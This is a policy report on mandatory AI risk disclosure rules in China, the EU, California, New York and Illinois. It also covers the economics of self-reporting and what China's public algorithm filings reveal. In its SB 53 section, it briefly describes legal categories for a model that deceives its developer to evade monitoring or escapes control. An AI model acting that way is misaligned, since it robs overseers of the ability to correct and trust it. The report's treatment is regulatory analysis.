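# Do mandatory self-reported risk disclosures give AI regulators usable insight?

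## What companies must report in China, the EU and California

Self-reported disclosure rules require companies to describe the risks of their own systems to a regulator, the public or both. Since 2022, China, the EU and California have each introduced such rules for some algorithms and AI models. Companies in China file records of the algorithms behind their public-facing apps. In the EU, the largest online platforms report every year on the harm their services may do to society. In California, developers of the most powerful AI models publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe.

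Regulators turn to self-reporting when they cannot inspect every system themselves. China's register alone held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). Companies also tend to know more about their systems than an inspector could find out. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the reasoning behind California's law is that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The state therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it.

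Do regulators learn anything usable from what the companies write? That depends on three properties of the statements.

A disclosure is specific if it states facts, numbers or commitments that an outsider could not have guessed. To take two invented examples, "the feed stops recommending diet videos to a user under 18 after the third in a day" is specific, and "we take the wellbeing of young users seriously" is not.

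A statement is verifiable if someone outside the company could check whether it is true. An outsider could check "The model refused 962 of the 1,000 requests in this published test set", but not "Our reviewers were satisfied with the model's refusals".

A statement is decision-relevant if it could change what a regulator does next. "The model crossed our threshold for help with biological weapons, and the planned safeguard is not ready" passes this test. "The app's menus come in 24 languages" fails because no regulator would act on it. It still passes other tests, since nobody would guess the number 24 and anyone can check it.

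### Algorithm filings and large-model filings in China

China's system grew out of three sets of rules, each of which required more companies to file. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, worked with other ministries to issue the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations. These have been in force since 1 March 2022 and cover systems that select, rank or push content to users.

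Article 24 of these provisions created the algorithm filing (*suanfa beian*), which applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". Pi and colleagues note that the regulations do not explicitly define either phrase. In practice, the requirement covers every public-facing AI service in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the company built them.

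A provider has ten working days from the start of the service to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes for publication. It must report any later change within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. Under Article 25, the regulator has thirty working days to accept a complete file, issue a number and publish the summary, or to refuse with reasons.

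The deep synthesis rules of 2022, in force since January 2023, extended the filing duty to services that generate or alter images, video, voice and other content. Article 19 of those rules also requires filings from companies that supply the underlying technology to such services. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires public-facing generative services with the same "public opinion" or "mobilization" qualities to pass a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions.

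An algorithm filing has three parts. The first identifies the company and names a responsible person, with proof of employment and a letter of commitment. The second describes the algorithm and includes the security self-assessment. The third describes the product: how users reach the algorithm, what the algorithm does at each step, how many people use the product each month, whether they can switch off personalisation, and how the product protects minors. The CAC supplies a different self-assessment template for each of seven categories of algorithm, including personalised recommendation, content filtering, scheduling (such as allocating work or deliveries) and generative services. According to Pi and colleagues, the templates for recommendation and ranking concentrate on bias, manipulation and user autonomy, while those for generative AI concentrate on national security, misinformation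 and harmful output.

The CAC makes little of this public. It publishes a plain-language summary that includes the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. It releases these summaries in batches as Word documents and offers no searchable database.

Large-model filing is a separate and stricter procedure with a less clear legal footing. Article 17 mentions a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but not a filing for models. The procedure developed around the security assessment and now runs partly online and partly through rounds of consultation and testing with local CAC offices. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for this arrangement. An algorithm filing concerns what a service does to its users, while a large-model filing concerns the underlying model's training data, its capabilities and how far the company can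 control it. Besides the usual materials, the company submits its service agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and evaluation test sets. The working benchmark is now a 2025 national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which covers audits of training data, monitoring of output and risk management after launch. The CAC publishes a separate list of the models that have completed the procedure. A developer that opens its own chatbot to the Chinese public must usually complete both filings.

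Under the 2022 provisions, if a company files nothing, officials may warn it, criticise it publicly and set a deadline for it to comply. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they may suspend updates to its content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). A company that obtains a filing with false materials faces the same range of fines, and the CAC also revokes the filing.

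These sums matter less than access to the market. The rules give companies ten working days after launch to file, but Pi and colleagues describe filing as a precondition for launch. Some app stores now require a filing number before they list an app, and have removed apps without one. In the most serious cases, the people responsible can face criminal liability. Some places, such as Shenzhen, also offer subsidies, which there reach up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

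### Risk reports and audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, meaning platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The DSA has no equivalent of China's filing number, so a platform may operate before anyone has read its report.

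Article 34 requires each very large platform to assess the systemic risks of its service once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act sorts systemic risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
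- negative effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

For each risk, the platform must consider how its systems contribute to it, including its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising, terms of service and use of data. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

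Article 35 then requires the platform to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The article lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, such as redesigning an interface, testing a recommendation algorithm or verifying users' ages, but leaves the choice to the platform. The Act prescribes no template for the risk report, and the first round went ahead without formal guidance from the Commission, as Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) points out.

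Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion in the audit report is positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two opinions, the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has one month to explain in an implementation report how it will carry them out or why it will not.

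Under Article 42, the platform must send its risk report to the Commission and to the national regulator of the country where it is established "without undue delay" once the report is finished. It must publish the report no later than three months after receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential business information from the published version, along with details that would weaken its security, endanger public security or harm users, but it must give the regulators the complete text and its reasons for each removal.

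Under the publication rule, the public sees risk assessments long after they are due. The Commission designated the first nineteen very large platforms in April 2023, and their first assessments were due at the end of that August. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, all nineteen published their first risk reports and audit reports in late 2024. Snap's and Google's risk reports are dated August 2023. The deadline for the second round of assessments had already passed when the public could first read these reports.

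The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to assess or mitigate risks, commission an audit or publish the required reports. The limit is 1 per cent for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a Commission request. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the platform complies.

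### From the Seoul commitments to SB 53

Disclosure about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began with voluntary commitments, and nobody had the power to penalise companies that broke them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company would assess and limit severe risks, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

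In 2024, California's legislators debated a tougher bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert working group, which recommended an approach based on transparency.

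The sponsors of the successor bill, SB 53, scaled it back further as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made assessments of models used inside the company confidential. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

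California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published voluntary frameworks, but found that not all of them provided reporting that was "consistent and sufficient". The findings are reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the reporting duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

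These risks are far narrower than those in the DSA. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

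A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

- use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards
- review of both before a model is deployed or put to extensive internal use
- outside assessors
- updates to the framework
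- security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- response to incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The developer chooses what goes in the framework because the law does not prescribe particular standards, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed. But the developer must explain whether and how it assesses and manages these risks. It must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

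Every frontier developer must also publish a model report, which the statute calls a "transparency report", by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

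Neither document goes to an official for approval. Large frontier developers separately send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The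 fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike the DSA, SB 53 does not include a general requirement to send the unredacted text to a regulator.

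Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also produce model reports and incident reports. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks who report concerns to the authorities, which gives the state a source of information that the company does not write.

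### The EU's AI Office, New York and Illinois

Besides the DSA, the EU has a disclosure regime for developers of general-purpose AI. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how a developer can meet the resulting duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A developer that has not signed must show compliance another way.

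A signatory writes two main documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first is its safety framework, which it must send unredacted within five business days of adopting it. The second is a model report, due by the time the model reaches the EU market, which contains a description of the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards, any reports by outside evaluators, and the developer's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident ranges from two days, for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The public receives much less than in California, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of the two documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.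 Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other American states have copied much of California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around written and published safety frameworks, which includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states that have enacted such laws, California, New York and Illinois, and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of their statutes.

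New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and take effect on 1 January 2027. The thresholds and the ten framework topics are the same as California's. The differences lie in the detail of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026):

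- A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.
- It has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the quarterly one, and may add reporting requirements by regulation.
- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

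New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles China's ban on offering a service without a filing, but New York's statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not risk.

Illinois requires the audit that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed, also starts the framework duty in 2028. The auditor may hold no financial interest in the developer,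 sees the unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted audit report and send the same redacted copy to the state. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same penalties as New York's, $1 million and then $3 million.

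### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who must report | What they write | Who receives it | What the public sees | Main deadlines | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Public-facing services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" | Company, algorithm and product details; self-assessment | CAC | Public summary | 10 working days after launch or change, but before launch in practice | 100,000 yuan under the 2022 provisions; removal from the market |
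| China, large-model filing | Public-facing generative AI | Security assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test sets | CAC, through its local offices | List of models that have completed the procedure | Before launch | No launch, or forced takedown |
| EU, DSA | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Yearly risk report; response to the auditor's recommendations | Commission and national regulator | Risk, audit and implementation reports, with redactions | Publication within 3 months of receiving the audit report | 6% of worldwide turnover |
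| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Framework 5 business days after adoption; model report by market launch; incidents 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services (summaries and incidents only) | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Model report by deployment; incidents 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
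| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed statements | Incidents 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from 2027; audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York; an independent auditor adds a yearly report | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | Incidents 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; audit report published within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million |

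## What theory and older disclosure rules predict

All these regimes ask companies for information that may count against them. Economists have modelled that problem since the early 1980s, and regulators of food and chemicals faced it long before anyone regulated AI. In these models, self-reports can be very informative, but only under conditions that an AI regulator cannot assume.

### Why silence can give a company away

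The most optimistic result comes from research on sales. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) finds that a seller can't hide a poor product by saying nothing, because buyers assume the worst that the label allows. For example, a box might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, the buyer can count the apples after the sale, and the law forbids lying but allows silence. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, they infer that a box with no label is empty, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

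Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and listed a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator among its possible applications. Economists call this result unravelling because each disclosure makes the remaining silent firms look worse.

Suppose five AI developers each have a different risk level, from 1 (the safest) to 5. The regulator knows this but cannot tell which firm is which. It inspects firms more heavily when it believes they are riskier, so every firm wants to look safe. Any firm can publish a test result that proves its level, at no cost. If all five stay silent, the regulator treats each of them as a 3. The firm at level 1 therefore gains by publishing. This raises the average level of the other four to 3.5, which gives the firm at level 2 more reason to publish.

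| Levels still silent | Average risk of a silent firm | Next to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Level 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | Level 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | Level 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | Level 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

The regulator now knows the level of every firm, including the one that published nothing.

These firms published without being ordered to. Grossman asked whether a law that requires disclosure adds anything to a law against lying, and under these conditions it does not. A disclosure mandate can help only when one of the conditions fails, and it remedies some failures better than others.

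### Where unravelling stops

A mandate is least useful when nobody can check the statements. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". The claim is too vague to test, so the worst doctor can make it too. Likewise, a developer at level 5 can write that it takes a rigorous approach to safety, in the same words as the developer at level 1, so the regulator again treats all five as a 3. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, unravelling depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. But such laws deter only statements that someone could prove false.

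Disclosure may also cost firms too much, because tests cost money and the published details may help rivals or attackers. Suppose publishing costs a firm as much as the extra inspections that come with 1.25 levels of risk. The firm at level 1 still publishes, because doing so lowers the regulator's estimate of its risk by two levels. The firm at level 2 then publishes too, for a reduction of one and a half levels. The firm at level 3 would get a reduction of only one level, so it stays silent. Disclosure can stop there, leaving the regulator unable to tell levels 3, 4 and 5 apart. A mandate helps in this case because firms can no longer stay silent, although redactions still let them withhold some details.

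The regulator must also be able to notice what is missing. In Milgrom's basic model, the buyer can verify a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows, but AI regulators can rarely verify such a claim. Suppose half the firms at every risk level never ran the test, and the regulator cannot tell which. The silent firms then include untested ones, whose average risk is 3, as well as tested ones that are withholding bad results. If the tested firms at levels 4 and 5 stay silent, the average risk among all silent firms is about 3.4. Silence makes these tested firms look safer than they are, so they have no reason to disclose their results.

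Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. A developer that ran 40 safety tests and had room for ten would publish its ten best results. A sceptical reader could infer that the other 30 were no better than the worst of the ten, but not how much worse they were. A mandate helps to the extent that it lists what developers must report. California's officials can easily see whether a developer has skipped one of the ten framework topics in SB 53, but not whether it has left out a test within a topic.

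People are also less suspicious than the models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. A regulator's staff may do better because they regularly read reports and see the same companies every year, but this experience helps only if they later find out what a company left out.

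### When a company will admit a breach

A company that has broken a rule has to weigh the penalty for confessing against the risk of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, put this choice in a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch a violator who keeps quiet, *s* the penalty if they do, and *r* the penalty for a violator who comes forward. The violator reports only if

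*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

It commits the violation only if the benefit is at least the smaller of *r* and *p* × *s*.

Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a developer with a 10 per cent chance of being caught would lose $100,000 on average by staying silent, so it would confess only if confessing cost $100,000 or less. If it had to pay the full $1 million either way, it would stay silent unless detection was certain. A separate fine for concealment would make confession more likely. If the state could fine a silent violator $2 million in total, a developer facing a $1 million fine for confessing would have a financial reason to confess once the chance of detection reached 50 per cent.

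Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to include inspectors' mistakes. If half of all inspections of guilty firms find nothing, the chance of detection falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and the most a developer would pay to confess falls to $50,000. Confessing also brings bad press, lost customers and closer scrutiny, so a company may hesitate to report even an incident that broke no rule.

These sums are small compared with the value of launching a model on time. A developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine, and it takes in the expected fine of $100,000 in under two hours. A delay would cost only part of that revenue, but even at 1 per cent, the loss would exceed the expected fine within eight days. On these assumptions, the fine alone would not make it financially worthwhile for a developer to delay a model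 until a safeguard was ready.

Cutting the penalty for confession to $100,000 would not change that decision either. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, *r* equals *p* × *s*. Violators come forward and the authorities save the cost of looking for them, but committing the violation is as attractive as it would be without self-reporting at the same *p* and *s*. The lower penalty for confessing gives the state information but no extra deterrence, which would require a higher penalty for those who are caught or a better chance of catching them. The EU has chosen much higher penalties. For a platform with a turnover of €10 billion, the DSA's maximum fine is €600 million, and a 10 per cent chance of paying it is an expected cost of €60 million, or about two days' turnover.

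The chance of detection also differs between duties. Anyone can see that a developer has published no safety framework, and a Chinese app store can see that an app has no filing number, so regulators should expect companies to produce the required document on time in nearly all cases. They should be less confident that its contents are complete, because a missing bad test result is much harder to spot. Employees who report concerns make such omissions riskier, and SB 53's protections for them may matter most here.

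Kaplow and Shavell also point out that some firms fail to report because they do not know what they have done. Their example is a company that uses a chemical without realising the law classes it as toxic. An AI developer may also not know what its model can do, and changing the fines would not make it report a danger it has not found.

### The case for reports that teach regulators little

A risk report may be worth requiring for its effect on the company that writes it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that make firms plan how to achieve a public goal but let them choose the method. Regulators more often prescribe a technology, which works badly when firms differ widely or change quickly, or set a standard for results, which works badly when regulators cannot measure those results cheaply. AI has both problems, because developers' methods change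 quickly and nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens.

Meat and poultry plants in the United States have worked under such rules since the late 1990s. Each plant must identify the points in its production where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor them, and plan how it will respond if a reading exceeds the limit. A 1992 rule on chemical accidents applies a similar approach to more than 25,000 facilities. Massachusetts has a version with almost no public disclosure, which requires large users of toxic chemicals to trace how the chemicals move through their plants and write a plan to use less of them. A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, but the public never sees it and the firm does not have to carry it out.

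Coglianese and Lazer offer a reason why a confidential plan that a firm need not carry out could change what the firm does. They argue that managers often leave improvements undiscovered because the likely savings do not justify the search. Once the law has forced them to search, they may find changes that benefit both the firm and the public. If this is right, a DSA risk report that no regulator finds useful could still have led a platform's engineers to fix a recommendation algorithm.

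The same flexibility lets a firm treat planning as a formality. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms will spend as little as they can on the analysis and choose the plan that is cheapest to carry out. A duty to follow the plan, such as California's, stops a company from ignoring its promises. But it also lets the state fine the company for breaking any specific promise, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

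Regulators can respond by dictating more of the plan's contents. The Massachusetts statute asks for an evaluation of "appropriate" technologies and procedures, a word that gives an inspector little to enforce. The federal rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. This detail takes away some of the freedom that justified the approach. Among the AI regimes, the DSA is closer to the Massachusetts statute, while China's seven self-assessment templates are closer to the chemical rules.

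In addition to written plans, food regulators have federal inspectors who work in meat plants continuously and can read the plants' records, and the Department of Agriculture tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Even with this access, some early data on the regulators' capacity to judge the plans were "troubling", according to Coglianese and Lazer. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies can produce positive results, but that these are probably not large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. This is a fair reason to keep requiring risk reports even if regulators learn little from them, but not to rely on those reports alone.

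### How AI differs from the older cases

Buyers in Grossman's model can use information that regulators cannot. A buyer who learns that a box holds one apple fewer can offer slightly less for it. But a regulator usually has to decide whether to open an investigation, and a small piece of news, even a specific one, may not change that decision.

Kaplow and Shavell note that under American environmental law, a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances may face fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency also reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. Looking across many areas of law, Kaplow and Shavell judged that the incentives to report violations often seemed weak, because the reduction in penalty was often modest even when a violator who stayed silent had a substantial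 chance of escaping punishment.

Even a generous discount would achieve less in AI than in environmental regulation. When disclosure is voluntary, regulators can distinguish companies that report violations from those that keep quiet, but they can't do so in the same way when every developer must write a report. Environmental inspectors can also measure many discharges and compare them with a legal limit, while no instrument can confirm a developer's judgement that its remaining risk is acceptable.

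California has an advantage over the chemical regulators because its heaviest duties cover only a few developers, so officials could read every document closely and compare it with the previous year's. This would be much harder with China's register, which lists thousands of algorithms. Food regulators can learn from illnesses that some safety plans do not work. Coglianese and Lazer cite an official estimate of 76 million illnesses a year from unsafe food in the United States, which is enough to give inspectors that evidence, but a regulator of catastrophic AI risk has to find the bad plans before the harm occurs.

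## What China's public filing summaries reveal

The CAC published its first 30 public summaries in August 2022, more than two years before the first DSA risk reports came out. Companies did not appear to have handed over their code, Sheehan and Du (2022) concluded in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, based on the summaries and the register's user manual. Caixin Global's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) reported that the CAC "for now requires only basic information". Some observers, however, thought the regulator had obtained the companies' secrets. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* called the release "quite monumental" because a major regulator had for the first time "gained access to the algorithms" in its jurisdiction.

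### Weibo's hot-search formula and Douyin's feed

The CAC's first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has one row per algorithm, with a sentence or so describing its main purpose. According to NetEase's row, its news app uses a reader's past clicks and matching tags to push news that may interest them. According to 360 Search's row, the search engine finds web pages that match the words a user types. People could learn both of these things without a register.

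Companies also supply a longer public description, usually a single page of short answers under six headings such as "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Sheehan and Du found these pages almost empty of meaningful detail. Their example is the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, which ranks the topics of the moment. Weibo's description amounts to this formula:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

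Sheehan and Du write that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm "could essentially guess" Weibo's formula. But nobody could guess how Weibo sets the coefficient, and the coefficient can decide the ranking. Suppose topic A scores 500 for searches, 200 for discussion and 100 for dissemination, and topic B scores 300, 200 and 200. With a coefficient of 1 for both, A leads by 800 to 700. If B's coefficient is 1.2, its total rises to 840 and it ranks first. An outsider who saw B at the top could not tell whether Weibo had followed its formula, because almost any ranking fits some set of coefficients.

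The formula also has no term for payment or for decisions by Weibo's staff, so an official could not use it to learn whether either affects the rankings. Wu and Wang (2025), in *从公共镜像到算法商品*, a study of hot-search lists across Chinese platforms, argue that complicated parameters leave room for manipulation and that platforms turn attention into something they can trade. They want platforms that sell places on these lists to label them and make the prices public.

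Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, gives a better description, which is translated in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*. Most of it is what any user of a video app would expect: Douyin collects information about the device, the location and the user's behaviour, estimates how likely the user is to interact with each video, and adjusts its choices as the user watches. Some of the wording is close to the regulation's. Article 12 of the 2022 provisions encourages companies to use "scattering interventions" in their rankings, and Douyin lists "scattering" and "intervention" among its methods.

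One passage does contain two details that a reader could not have been sure of already. Douyin has an "interest exploration" mechanism to keep people from seeing only more of what they already like. Each round of recommendations includes a certain portion of content from categories the user has seldom watched, and Douyin also adds a piece of random content.

But Douyin gives no figure for the portion, so it could be one video in five or one in five hundred. A researcher with test accounts could measure how varied their feeds are, but would almost have to find no unfamiliar videos at all to disprove the statement. The passage is therefore somewhat specific and barely verifiable. An official could use it mainly as a reason to ask how large the portion is.

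### What companies file and what the CAC publishes

Officials receive more information than the public summaries contain. Sheehan and Du went through the screenshots in the user manual that the CAC published in February 2022 for companies that had to file, as did Pekingnology. The table lists the fields they found beside the public ones.

| Part of the filing | What the company enters | What the CAC publishes |
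|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, type, address, licence, monthly active users | Name |
| Product | Name, service, means of access, type of user, whether users must register under their real names, earlier government approvals; a description of each function in under 500 characters | Name |
| Basic features of the algorithm | Name, type, launch date, version number, field of application | Name and category |
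| Description | Up to 200 characters, plus a use chosen from a menu | Main purpose, often in one sentence |
| Input data | Menu choices on the kind of data; yes or no on biometric and identity information | No field |
| Training data | Names and short descriptions of open-source and in-house datasets (optional) | No field |
| Security self-assessment | A file of up to 20 MB | No field |
| Text for the public | A file of up to 20 MB | The company's own description |
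| "Algorithm strategy" and "risk and prevention mechanism" | Pages not shown in the manual | No field |

Much of the form would not help an official understand an algorithm. Its description field holds only 200 Chinese characters, which is a short paragraph. Douyin's public description is about 300 words in English and would almost certainly not fit, so on this one point the public may have more to read than the field provides.

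The two readings of the manual differ on training data. Sheehan and Du describe the names and sources of datasets as a requirement, and count it among the most significant things the manual revealed. Pekingnology says the section is optional, so a company could leave it entirely blank. If Pekingnology is right, the regulator would get this information mainly from companies that did not mind giving it. It could infer little from a blank section, since a company might have skipped it either to hide something or to save effort.

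The remaining parts, the self-assessment and the two missing pages, matter most for risk. Pekingnology looked for clues to the missing pages in the CAC's official explanation of the rules. The explanation lists algorithmic discrimination, higher prices for existing customers and designs that encourage addiction as problems, but it does not say what a company must write about them. Sheehan and Du also could not tell how the CAC defined "security" in the self-assessment. They thought it might mean control over public expression, which would fit an early group of filed algorithms that find and remove illegal content, but it might also cover attacks on the system or misuse of generative AI.

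The templates that Pi and colleagues later analysed answer part of this question. All seven require sections on risk mitigation and on the protection of users' rights. Beyond that they differ:

- The templates for recommendation, search and ranking require safeguards for the diversity of content.
- Only the template for scheduling, which covers delivery work, requires an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions.
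- Only the two templates for generative AI require a section on data security.

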